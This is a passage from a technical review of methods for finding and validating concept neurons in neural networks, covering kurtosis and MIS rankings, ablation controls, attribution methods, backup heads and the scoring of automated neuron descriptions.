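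In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) confirmed the mechanism in GPT-2 small. They replaced each tested neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding its scale fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two versions changed the model's error by similar amounts. For six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the scale fixed, so much of their effect passes through the normalisation. These neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, which the scoring step barely uses. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In text with repeated passages, entropy neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits its error when the repetition stops.

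*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a consistent result for GPT-2 medium, where switching off the top three such neurons changed the entropy far more than the prediction error.

The weight-norm ranking fails on entropy neurons, which matter to the model but adjust its confidence and don't represent any property of the input. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which shift predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency. A researcher looking for concept neurons can exclude entropy neurons before inspecting individual neurons, because these combine large weights with an almost uniform effect on the vocabulary.

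### A concentrated effect on the vocabulary

A neuron is more promising if it affects a small set of tokens and has little effect on the rest. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that scores tokens gives one number per token in the vocabulary, which approximates how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score. For a neuron that affects only a small set of tokens, these numbers have high kurtosis.

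Gurnee and colleagues found three common patterns:

| Type | Example | Distribution of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises the scores of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years | High kurtosis, positive skew |
| Suppression | Lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis | High kurtosis, negative skew |
| Partition | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others | High variance |

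Almost all the universal neurons in later layers had one of these patterns. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons became the more common type near the end. The same sequence appeared in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tested the kurtosis signal on neurons that earlier work had linked to specific concepts. In both Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, these neurons had clearly higher kurtosis than random neurons from the same layers. This is good evidence that the signal can be used to find one kind of concept neuron, although the earlier work may have favoured concepts that show up in the vocabulary.

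This signal can miss meaningful neurons. Partition neurons have an obvious meaning, but those that split the vocabulary evenly have low kurtosis, for the same reason as the 50% neuron above. Early neurons act mainly through later layers, so their direct effect on the vocabulary may reveal little. A neuron's effect on the next token can also differ from what activates the neuron. For example, text inside parentheses can contain almost any word, so a neuron that activates on it need not favour a particular set of tokens.

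### Scoring interpretability without people

Another approach is to ask whether a neuron's most activating inputs look alike. Testing this with people is expensive. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* estimates that covering the roughly 7,000 units of one image network, GoogLeNet, would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. Their Machine Interpretability Score, which later work calls the Mechanistic Interpretability Score (MIS), takes four steps:

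1. Collect nine images that strongly activate the unit (E⁺) and nine that activate it least (E⁻).
2. Take two further images, one strongly activating (q⁺) and one weakly activating (q⁻).
3. Compute each new image's average similarity s to the two sets, and convert the results into the probability of telling the new images apart:

p = sigmoid( α × [ (s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)) ] )

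4. Repeat this 20 times with different images, and average p.

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human scores. If q⁺ has similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the two sets, and q⁻ has similarities of 0.25 and 0.35, the value in square brackets is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. With α = 6, p is 0.86. If all four similarities are equal, p is 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing.

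The MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores for individual units. Because the human scores are noisy, Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only 0.82. They also used the MIS to predict how well people would do on untested units. They picked the units with the highest and lowest MIS from two networks and recruited 236 people to judge them. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring ones.

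The main weakness of MIS is that it favours simple features. An untrained network already scores above chance, apparently because its units respond to colour. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained an image classifier for 100 passes through the data, the average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass, then fell while accuracy kept rising. They suggest that more complex detectors replace early ones for colours and simple shapes. Across 835 networks, the more accurate ones also tended to have lower scores. Ranking neurons by MIS may therefore place plain colour detectors above neurons for the concepts that make a network good at its task.

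The score also depends on how the program measures similarity. Using an older similarity measure lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.80 to about 0.5. A unit that responds to an abstract concept shared by images that look nothing alike would score badly under any measure based on appearance.

Even a unit with a high score may be clear only for the images that activate it most. In the human experiments, accuracy dropped sharply when the new images came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the top, and units that were easy at the top were not reliably easy at the 99th percentile. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) depends less on a few top images because it compares all pairs in a large collection and gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the neuron strongly. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse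 Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) also does without the outside similarity program, and its score largely agrees with the similarity-based one.

A neuron that responds to one broad concept can also have the same average similarity between its examples as a neuron that responds to two narrow ones. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) therefore scores clarity separately from polysemanticity, which it measures by checking whether a unit's example images contain several distinct meanings. This could detect the neuron that responds to both legal text and recipes, which the shape statistics cannot do.

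### Clustering first and naming later

The rankings so far start from neurons. A researcher can also start from groups of inputs that the network treats alike, then name the groups, and then look for neurons. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) introduced a version of this for the language model BERT and found groups that don't appear in predefined lists of concepts.

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, applied the method to five models. From 250,000 news sentences, they kept about 25,000 different words in ten contexts each. Each occurrence of a word is represented by its activations, one per neuron in the layer. The algorithm starts with each occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters, until 600 remain. ChatGPT then named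 each cluster from its words. The clusters included tennis players' names, locations in New York City, and cities and universities in the southeastern United States. Few linguists would have included these concepts in a list made in advance.

Each cluster then serves as a set of labels. Mousi and colleagues scored every neuron by its average activation on the cluster's words minus its average on a random set. This is much like the simplest list-based score, except that the list comes from the network instead of a person.

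The researcher still has to choose the number of clusters. Mousi and colleagues report that standard methods for this were unreliable, and that 600 to 1,000 clusters was a workable compromise. Each occurrence of a word can belong to only one cluster, even though it can be a plural noun, a sports term and part of a parenthesis at once.

A more serious problem for finding concept neurons is that clustering can miss a concept that a single neuron encodes perfectly. Suppose that a layer has 768 independent neurons with variance 1, and that one of them encodes a concept as 1 or −1. The other 767 neurons contribute about 1,534 to the squared distance between two random occurrences, and this contribution typically varies by about 78 from pair to pair. A difference in the concept adds only 4, so the early merges would barely depend on it. Clustering is better at finding concepts that affect many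 neurons at once.

### A search in a tabular model

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for concept neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. "Grandmother cell" is neuroscientists' term for a neuron that responds to only one concept. The search needs only one network and trains no probe, but it uses a given list of concepts, the diagnosis codes of emergency patients, so it cannot find a concept that isn't on the list. Its scores still provide a way to measure whether a neuron is specific to one listed concept.

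They first measured the mutual information between each of the model's 2,304 neurons and each diagnosis, then computed

surprisal = −log(share of neurons with at least as much information about the diagnosis)
selectivity = surprisal for this diagnosis / sum of the neuron's surprisals for all diagnoses

The most informative neuron for a diagnosis has a surprisal of log 2,304 = 7.74. A selectivity of 1 would mean that the neuron stands out for one diagnosis and no other. For each of four prediction tasks, they picked the neuron and diagnosis with the best balance of the two scores:

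| Task | Diagnosis group | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results are statistically significant. The best result, a surprisal of 6.13, corresponds to fifth place among the 2,304 neurons, so four other neurons are more informative about the same diagnosis. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found moderately selective neurons but no grandmother cells.

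The p-values may be unreliable because they are calculated as if the scores were independent, but diagnosis codes overlap and form a hierarchy. Selectivity also depends on which diagnoses are on the list. Adding one can lower a neuron's selectivity but never raise it, and a neuron that responds to something outside the list can look more selective than it is.

### Agreement with rankings across networks

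Activation shape is clearly linked to universality for groups of neurons, but kurtosis is not a good substitute for a second network. Suppose that 80% of the 1,253 universal neurons in GPT2-medium were among the top tenth of all neurons by kurtosis. Only about 1,000 of the roughly 9,830 neurons in that tenth, or 10%, would be universal. This is eight times the share in the whole model, so the ranking would save a lot of work, but nine in ten candidates would still lack good counterparts in other networks. Part of the link may also come from how universality is measured, since subtracting the random baseline probably favours rarely active neurons.

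Zhou and Klindt used the MIS as the automated score in their comparison of networks. They found that it agrees with cross-network ranking in image networks and, more weakly, in language models.

A neuron can score highly in both kinds of ranking and still track something trivial. The most common universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are active when the current token is one particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found universal neurons that respond most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, for instance when it contains a comma. Such neurons are sparse, consistent and easy to describe, but we learn little from them that we couldn't see by reading the text.

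A simple remedy is to measure how much of each neuron's variance is explained by the current token, the previous token and the position in the text, and to examine last the neurons that these largely explain. This requires no list of concepts and leaves more time for neurons whose activation depends on context. Another option is to rank neurons by how much the output changes when each is removed, which requires intervening in the network.

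## Testing whether the top-ranked neurons affect the output

A neuron can match its counterparts in other networks almost perfectly and still have no effect on its own network's output. Ablation tests for an effect by switching neurons off and measuring how much worse the network performs. Most experiments switch off whole groups, because one neuron among thousands often changes the output too little to measure. A typical experiment has five steps:

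1. Rank the neurons on one set of inputs.
2. Measure the intact network's performance on a second set.
3. Switch off the top k neurons, for increasing values of k, and measure the performance each time.
4. Start again from the intact network and do the same from the bottom of the ranking.
5. Plot the loss of performance against k for both ends.

If the ranking picks out neurons that the network relies on, the loss should grow much faster from the top than from the bottom.

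### Erasing neurons from a translation network

Bau and colleagues ran this test on their translation networks. They let the encoder read the whole English sentence, then set the chosen neurons to zero at every word, before the decoder used them to write the translation. The encoder had already finished by then, so zeroing these neurons could not change the values of its other neurons.

They measured quality with BLEU, a standard score for machine translation that ranges from 0 to 100. It depends on how many short word sequences a translation shares with one written by a person:

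BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the human version, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to sequences of four. B is 1, or lower if the translation is shorter than the human version. Suppose the human version is "the committee supported the efforts of the authorities" and the network outputs "backed" instead of "supported". The four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5. Their product is 1/8, whose fourth root is 0.59, so a single acceptable synonym lowers the score from 100 to 59. BLEU is therefore only informative over many sentences.

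In an English–Spanish network, erasing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, whether the ranking used maximum correlation, minimum correlation or regression. Erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3 points. Other language pairs showed the same pattern.

SVCCA ranks directions, so Bau and colleagues erased the top directions by projecting the activations onto the space spanned by the rest. Erasing just the top five lowered the translation score by 15 points. This drop can't be compared directly with the effect of erasing neurons, because each direction can combine all 500 of them. Nine of the top ten directions mainly track which word the network is processing, and the decoder can hardly translate without that information. The large drop is therefore unsurprising and isn't evidence of a new concept.

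Showing that a ranking's top neurons matter more than its bottom ones is a weak test of the ranking. Erasing a neuron that barely varies usually has little effect on the output, and the neuron would also have a low correlation score if its small fluctuations were mostly noise that no other network shares. But a simple ranking by variance would also put it at the bottom. Bau and colleagues compared only the top with the bottom, so their experiment doesn't show that comparing networks identifies important neurons better than variance does.

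The regression ranking suggests that variance isn't the whole explanation. It uses the raw error, which favours neurons with low variance unless researchers rescale the activations first, yet its top 50 neurons affected the output about as much as those of the other rankings. A direct test would add two curves to the plot, one for neurons ranked by variance and one for random neurons.

### Zero, the mean or the value on another input

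Setting a neuron to zero seems the natural way to switch it off, but zero may be far from its usual activations. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the common methods on one scale. They take two inputs that differ in a single respect, such as a true statement and a false one. If a neuron outputs a on the input of interest and a′ on its partner, replacing its activation with v amounts to a dose of

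λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. Suppose that a neuron outputs 6 on past-tense verbs and 4 on present-tense verbs, and averages 4.5 over ordinary text:

| Replacement | Dose for a past-tense verb | Dose for a present-tense verb |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | 5 |
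| Average over the text | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value on the partner | −1 | −1 |

Zeroing this neuron on a past-tense verb lowers its activation by 6, three times the real difference in activation between past and present. On a present-tense verb, zeroing moves the activation further from its past-tense value, which exaggerates the signal that zeroing should remove. The experiment then measures the network's reaction to an abnormal activation, and this reaction may be much larger than the effect of losing information about tense.

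Replacing a neuron's activation with its average keeps the activation within a normal range. Using the value from the other input in a matched pair does too, but it reverses the concept instead of removing it. Building matched pairs also usually requires knowing the concept in advance. Without a known concept, a researcher can use values from random inputs and average the results over many draws.

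Setting a neuron to zero is reasonable if it is off most of the time, as universal neurons in GPT-2 tend to be, because zero is then close to its usual value. For other neurons, the average is a safer default. The choice doesn't always matter. In their study of verb agreement, Arora and colleagues reached the same overall conclusions whether they used zero or the average.

### Ablating universal neurons in GPT-2

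Nandan and colleagues tested the universal neurons of five GPT2-small models. At the last of the three training stages they studied, 5.71% of neurons passed the usual threshold of 0.5. More than 90% of universal neurons in the last two of the twelve layers remained universal from one stage to the next. The share was lower in the layers just before the middle.

They then set neurons to zero and measured the effect in two ways. One was the increase in the loss, the model's prediction error. The other was KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move:

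KL = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of token x before and after ablation. The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the result is an average over positions in the text. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 80% and 20% to 50% each, the KL divergence is 0.19. Any change in the probabilities raises the KL divergence, even one that improves the predictions, while the loss rises only if the predictions get worse.

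By both measures, ablating universal neurons had a much larger effect than ablating the others, at every stage of training and at thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. But the paper doesn't give the size of the control group. Nandan and colleagues write that "ablating all non-universal neurons" barely changed the output. At the last stage, this would mean removing about 34,800 of GPT2-small's 36,864 neurons, or 94%, and leaving an average of about 175 of the 3,072 in each MLP block. The model would be very unlikely to predict almost normally after that, so the control group was probably smaller, perhaps the same size as the universal group.

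If the two groups were equal in size, the result is good evidence that universal neurons matter more than average. But it doesn't show that universality is the reason, because universal neurons tend to have large weights, which could produce large effects by themselves. A better control group would have weights of similar size.

Nandan and colleagues also found that ablating universal neurons had by far the largest effect in the first layer, and suggest that these neurons are especially critical. The layer itself may partly explain this. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) set the whole first MLP block of Pythia-1B to its average at the subject word of each sentence. This raised the prediction error from 4.05 to 4.86, while the same change to a later block had almost no effect. Controls should therefore come from the same layers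 as the neurons being tested. Nandan and colleagues compared universal and other neurons within each layer, but the size of these control groups is equally uncertain.

### Estimating every neuron's effect at once

Ablating neurons one at a time requires at least one run of the network for each neuron. Attribution methods estimate all the effects together. The basic formula is

estimated effect of neuron i = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) × ∂M/∂aᵢ

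Here M is a number calculated from the output, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". The neuron's activation is aᵢ, and aᵢ′ is the value that would replace it, such as zero. The derivative ∂M/∂aᵢ is the rate at which M changes with the activation. A single backward pass, which training also uses, computes this derivative for every neuron. Yao and colleagues needed about 40 seconds to score all 131,072 MLP neurons of Pythia-1B at one word position, using 400 examples. One ablation test took one to two seconds, so testing each neuron separately would take at least 36 hours.

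The formula assumes that M changes at a constant rate. Suppose that M is the smaller of a and 1, and that a is 5. Setting the neuron to zero lowers M from 1 to 0, but the derivative at 5 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. Two refinements correct this:

- Integrated gradients averages the derivative over many points between the two activations. Between 0 and 5 the average is 1/5, which gives 5 × 1/5 = 1.
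- Relevance patching (RelP) replaces each nonlinear step with a multiplication that has the same output on the current input. Here the multiplier is 1/5, which also gives 1, but with only one backward pass.

Neither RelP nor integrated gradients is exact in a full network. Arora and colleagues compared them on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and RelP did better in almost all settings, even though integrated gradients used ten backward passes. They scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs. When they kept only about 200 top-ranked MLP neurons, counting a neuron separately at each word position, and set the others to their average activations, the model preferred the correct verb almost as strongly as before. When they set only those 200 to their averages, the preference nearly disappeared.

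Single neurons can also have large effects on reasoning tasks. Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Scaling one neuron's activation changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. For sums of two numbers below 100, they found neurons whose estimated effect depended on the last digit of the answer. Automatic descriptions based on these neurons' activations mostly mentioned numbers or dates and missed this role. Measuring a neuron's effects can therefore reveal a function that isn't obvious from the inputs that activate it.

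Attribution can bring back the need for a list of concepts, because the researcher has to choose M. For example, the difference between the scores for "are" and "is" is useful only to someone already interested in grammatical number. For the questions about capitals, Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest token scores, which doesn't require naming a concept. The loss on ordinary text could also serve as M.

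### The same behaviour in ten training runs

Yao and colleagues used RelP to find the neurons behind verb agreement in ten Pythia-410M models that differ only in their seed. The sentences had a phrase between subject and verb, such as "The key to the cabinet is". For each model, they estimated the smallest number of top-ranked neurons at the subject that passed two tests. First, setting these neurons to their average values had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Second, replacing their values with those from the matching sentence with "keys" had to shift the preference at least half as far as changing "key" to "keys" did.

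After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the models already had a median accuracy of 96.9% on verb agreement. Two of the ten runs later had training problems. The other eight needed between 345 and 766 neurons for agreement at this early stage but only 6 to 58 at the end of training, even though their behaviour had barely changed. A search for concept neurons may therefore find more in fully trained models than in early versions that perform equally well.

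The differences at the end of training also limit what matching neurons between models can find. If six neurons produce most of the effect on the output in one model and 58 share that role in another, a neuron with a large effect in the first may have no close counterpart in the second.

### Backups and counterweights

Switching off neurons one at a time can miss some that affect the output, because a network may have several components that can do the same job. Suppose two neurons, a and b, each have an activation of 1, and the network's output is a + b, capped at 1. Switching off either neuron leaves the output at 1, but switching off both lowers it to 0.

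*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied example in GPT2-small involving attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between word positions. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally help to produce this name, but removing them reduces its lead of 2.57 over "John" by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

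To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each remaining head's effect twice:

growth = effect after removing the main heads − effect in the intact model

They ranked the heads by how much their effect grew and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by chance. The probability was 0.94, compared with 0.60 when they ranked heads by their effect in the intact model. They also checked whether removing similar heads would expose the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 most similar to the main heads in depth and effect on the output. Removing these sets gave an average probability of 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed. The same method could be used to test neurons.

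Ahmad and colleagues offer another explanation for why the output persists after ablation. Even in the intact model, some components counteract a signal in proportion to its strength. Suppose that one neuron adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a later neuron subtracts 1 in response. Ablating the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The later neuron has only stopped subtracting, but it appears to be compensating for the ablation.

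They tested this idea on true and false statements in four language models. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They changed these neurons by various doses and measured the contribution E of other neurons and directions, which they had chosen because their output weights affect words for truth or falsehood. If the explanation is right, a straight line should describe each contribution:

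E(λ) = c + γλ

The constant c is the contribution when the dose is 0, and a negative slope γ identifies a counterweight. Of the 81 later neurons and directions that could respond, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two other doses fairly well. In GPT2-small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, so standing opposition seems to explain much, but perhaps not all, of the apparent compensation there.

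The effects of opposing neurons can also cancel when they are ablated together. Yao and colleagues reduced the agreement mechanism of Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one attention head. Of the eight neurons that act just before the verb, three push the output towards the correct form and five push it away. Ablating all eight could change the average preference for the correct form much less than ablating either group alone.

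### Large effects that have little to do with concepts

A network needs some kinds of information for nearly everything it does, so removing them causes widespread damage. Word position is the clearest example. In the English–Spanish network of Bau and colleagues, eight of the ten neurons with the highest minimum correlation mainly track a word's position in the sentence. The drop in BLEU after erasing the top-ranked neurons may largely show that translation depends on word order.

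To separate position from other information, a researcher can ablate a neuron by setting it to its average at each position instead of its overall average. This preserves what the neuron encodes about position and removes the rest. Position explains 92% of the variance of one top-ranked neuron in this network, so this method would remove only the other 8%. If translation quality barely drops, the neuron's importance comes from position.

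Neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text can also have large effects without representing a concept in language, and so can neurons that are always active. Arora and colleagues found 12 always-active neurons that had high attribution scores at many word positions in every dataset they traced, and excluded them by hand.

### Circular tests

If neurons are chosen by their measured effects and the same measurements are then reported, the effects will look large even if they are only noise. Suppose that none of GPT2-medium's 98,304 neurons has any effect, and that each measurement contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The 50 neurons with the largest measured effects would average about 3.5, but they would average about 0 when measured again on new inputs.

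Ranking neurons by correlation between networks avoids this problem because the correlations don't depend on the output. Attribution scores do, so they need to be tested on separate data. Yao and colleagues selected neurons on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 192 others. In Pythia-1B, setting the 18 neurons and the attention head to their averages removed 78% of the preference for the right verb. It removed 73% on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, so the result doesn't depend on their artificial sentences. But most of the effect may pass through the head, since ablating it alone removed 67%.

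Comparing the top-ranked neurons with random ones is a weak test, even on new data. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a 20-hour exploratory project on the model Gemma-2-2B, ranks neurons by the basic attribution formula. Changing the top 100 shifted the output score by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. The formula selects neurons for this kind of shift, so the difference mainly confirms that the formula works. Two other controls are more informative. Reversing the changes or applying them at the wrong word sharply weakened or reversed the effect. The formula also overestimated the effect of changing many neurons at once, so attribution scores are better for choosing candidates than for measuring their combined effect.

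### A minimum set of controls

An ablation experiment on top-ranked neurons should include at least the following:

1. **Separate data.** Rank the neurons on one set of inputs and measure the damage on another.
2. **Random groups.** Ablate at least 20 random groups with the same number of neurons from each layer as the top group. If the ranking were uninformative, the top group would do more damage than all 20 only about 5% of the time.
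3. **A simpler ranking.** Ablate an equally large group chosen by variance multiplied by the squared size of the output weights. This product measures how much a neuron's variation adds to the output of its layer.
4. **A second replacement value.** Use the average and values from random inputs, and check that the conclusion is the same.
5. **Position.** Repeat the test with each neuron's average at the same position.
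6. **Redundancy.** Ablate neurons with nearly identical activations together, and test lower-ranked neurons again after removing the top group.
7. **Full reporting.** Give the number of neurons in every group, the change in loss and the KL divergence.

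## Working out which concept a neuron encodes

Ablation can show that a neuron affects the output without showing what it encodes. To work that out, researchers look at the inputs that activate the neuron, describe what they have in common, and check how well the description predicts the neuron's activation on new inputs. They can also change the activation and see whether the output changes in the way the description implies. Many descriptions that seem convincing fail at least one of these tests.

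### Reading the inputs that activate a neuron

Researchers usually start with the 10 to 20 text excerpts in which the neuron reaches its highest activations, with the most strongly activating words highlighted. If activations can also be negative, the excerpts with the lowest activations are worth examining separately. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) shows a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose highest activations come from text with phrases such as "east coast" and whose lowest come from text about places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. A name based only on the highest activations would miss the contrast between east and west.

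In a language model that processes text from left to right, a neuron's activation on a word can depend only on that word and earlier ones. Describing a neuron as detecting "the word before a comma" therefore can't be literally correct, although the neuron may well activate where a comma is likely to follow.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of those it responds to. A neuron that is active on 1% of 10 million words is active 100,000 times, and the top 20 examples make up 0.02% of these. Weak and moderate activations can suggest a different concept. Bau and colleagues found a neuron in an English–Arabic translation network that is sensitive to years such as "2015", but it also responds to "7439th" and "10.15", so it probably detects four digits. United Nations documents are full of dates, so a short list of top examples could easily have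 suggested "year".

A simple precaution is to divide a neuron's activations into about ten bands, from weak to strong, and read a few random examples from each. It also helps to write new inputs that show which of several possible names fits best. For the year neuron, these might include "room 7439" and a year spelled out in words. If only the first activates the neuron, the name should refer to digits.

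Choi and colleagues described only the top examples and list this as a limitation. They noticed that some of the model's behaviours depended on neurons at lower activation levels, which their descriptions might not cover.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Reading examples by hand takes too long for a whole network. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the process for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read excerpts that strongly activate a neuron and wrote a short description. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts.

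Choi and colleagues developed a cheaper version for the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. Find the excerpts with the highest and lowest activations in a large collection of chats and web pages.
2. Show a language model 10 to 20 of these, with the activating words marked.
3. Generate 25 descriptions, varying the excerpts each time.
4. Score every description on new excerpts and keep the best.

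Generating several descriptions helps because the first idea is often wrong. For one neuron, the excerpts included a legal notice, a passage in Russian, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. A description that mentioned technical information and official documentation scored 0.01 out of 1. Another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The excerpts shared a string of letters, which is easy to miss when reading for the topic.

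The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. According to OpenAI's announcement, which has the same title as the GPT-2 paper, descriptions scored higher when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised each description based on the neuron's activations on them.

### Scoring a description

The standard score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The model that makes the predictions, called the simulator, sees the description and the text but not the activations. In this invented example, it uses a scale from 0 to 10 to test three descriptions of the same neuron:

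| | In | 2015 | members | ( | about | 40 | ) | left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | |
| "Numbers" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| "Parentheses and the text inside them" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same, but not the closing parenthesis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

For the second description, the products of the deviations from the mean add up to 120, and the squared deviations add up to 128 and 200. The score is 120 / √(128 × 200) = 0.75. The simulator wrongly predicts that the neuron is active on the closing parenthesis, and correcting that prediction raises the score to 0.97.

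A real test uses many excerpts. Choi and colleagues used the 20 with the highest activations and 5 chosen at random. Without the random excerpts, a vague description such as "English text" would have its score lowered only a little for predicting that the neuron is active everywhere.

Published averages vary widely:

| Descriptions | Network | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 0.15 |
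| Choi and colleagues, specially trained simulator | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.61 |
| Choi and colleagues, ordinary simulator | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.38 |

The last two rows are for the same descriptions of the same 100 neurons, so the simulator alone can change the average by more than 0.2. The rise since 2023 therefore can't all come from better descriptions. Scores also vary widely between neurons, which an average doesn't show. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that only about 1,000 of the GPT-2 XL neurons scored 0.8 or more.

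Choi and colleagues also compared their system with a human expert. The expert's descriptions scored an average of 0.55 with the trained simulator and 0.34 with the ordinary one, and the system scored higher with both. OpenAI, by contrast, had found GPT-4's descriptions worse than people's. But Choi and colleagues' comparison favours the system, because it could choose from 25 descriptions per neuron, while the expert wrote about three.

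### What a score can hide

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a stricter standard than correlation. If a description names a concept, the neuron should activate on all inputs that refer to the concept and on no others. The paper reports high error rates by this standard, even for the highest-confidence descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons.

A correlation over many excerpts also mixes the ability to recognise which excerpts activate the neuron with the ability to recognise which words do so within an excerpt. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separated these for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Predicting 1 for every word of the top five excerpts and 0 for every other word gave 0.227, although this rule ignores the description and treats all words in an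 excerpt alike. A description that identifies the right kind of text but not the right words could therefore score fairly well.

Giving the simulator another neuron's description is a useful control. On the same 400 neurons, a newer simulator scored an average of 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contain information about their neurons, even though the scores are low.

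Two scores that require less computation are based on yes-or-no answers from a language model. In detection, the model reads the description and judges whether each excerpt activates the neuron. In fuzzing, some words in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. Much of the research on these scores uses latents, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, but the scores also apply to neurons.

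In fuzzing, a judge can sometimes identify incorrect examples by counting the marked words, without using the description. In public results for GPT-2 small latents, Chen found that incorrect examples had 3.6 marked words on average and correct ones 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and was told how many the incorrect examples had, reached 96.9% accuracy averaged over the two kinds of example, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions. One of these models probably hadn't used the shortcut, because its accuracy barely changed when Chen equalised the number of marks, but a high score alone could not have shown this.

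The same latent can also get different scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored latents from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means every latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means the scores are not reproducible.

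| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

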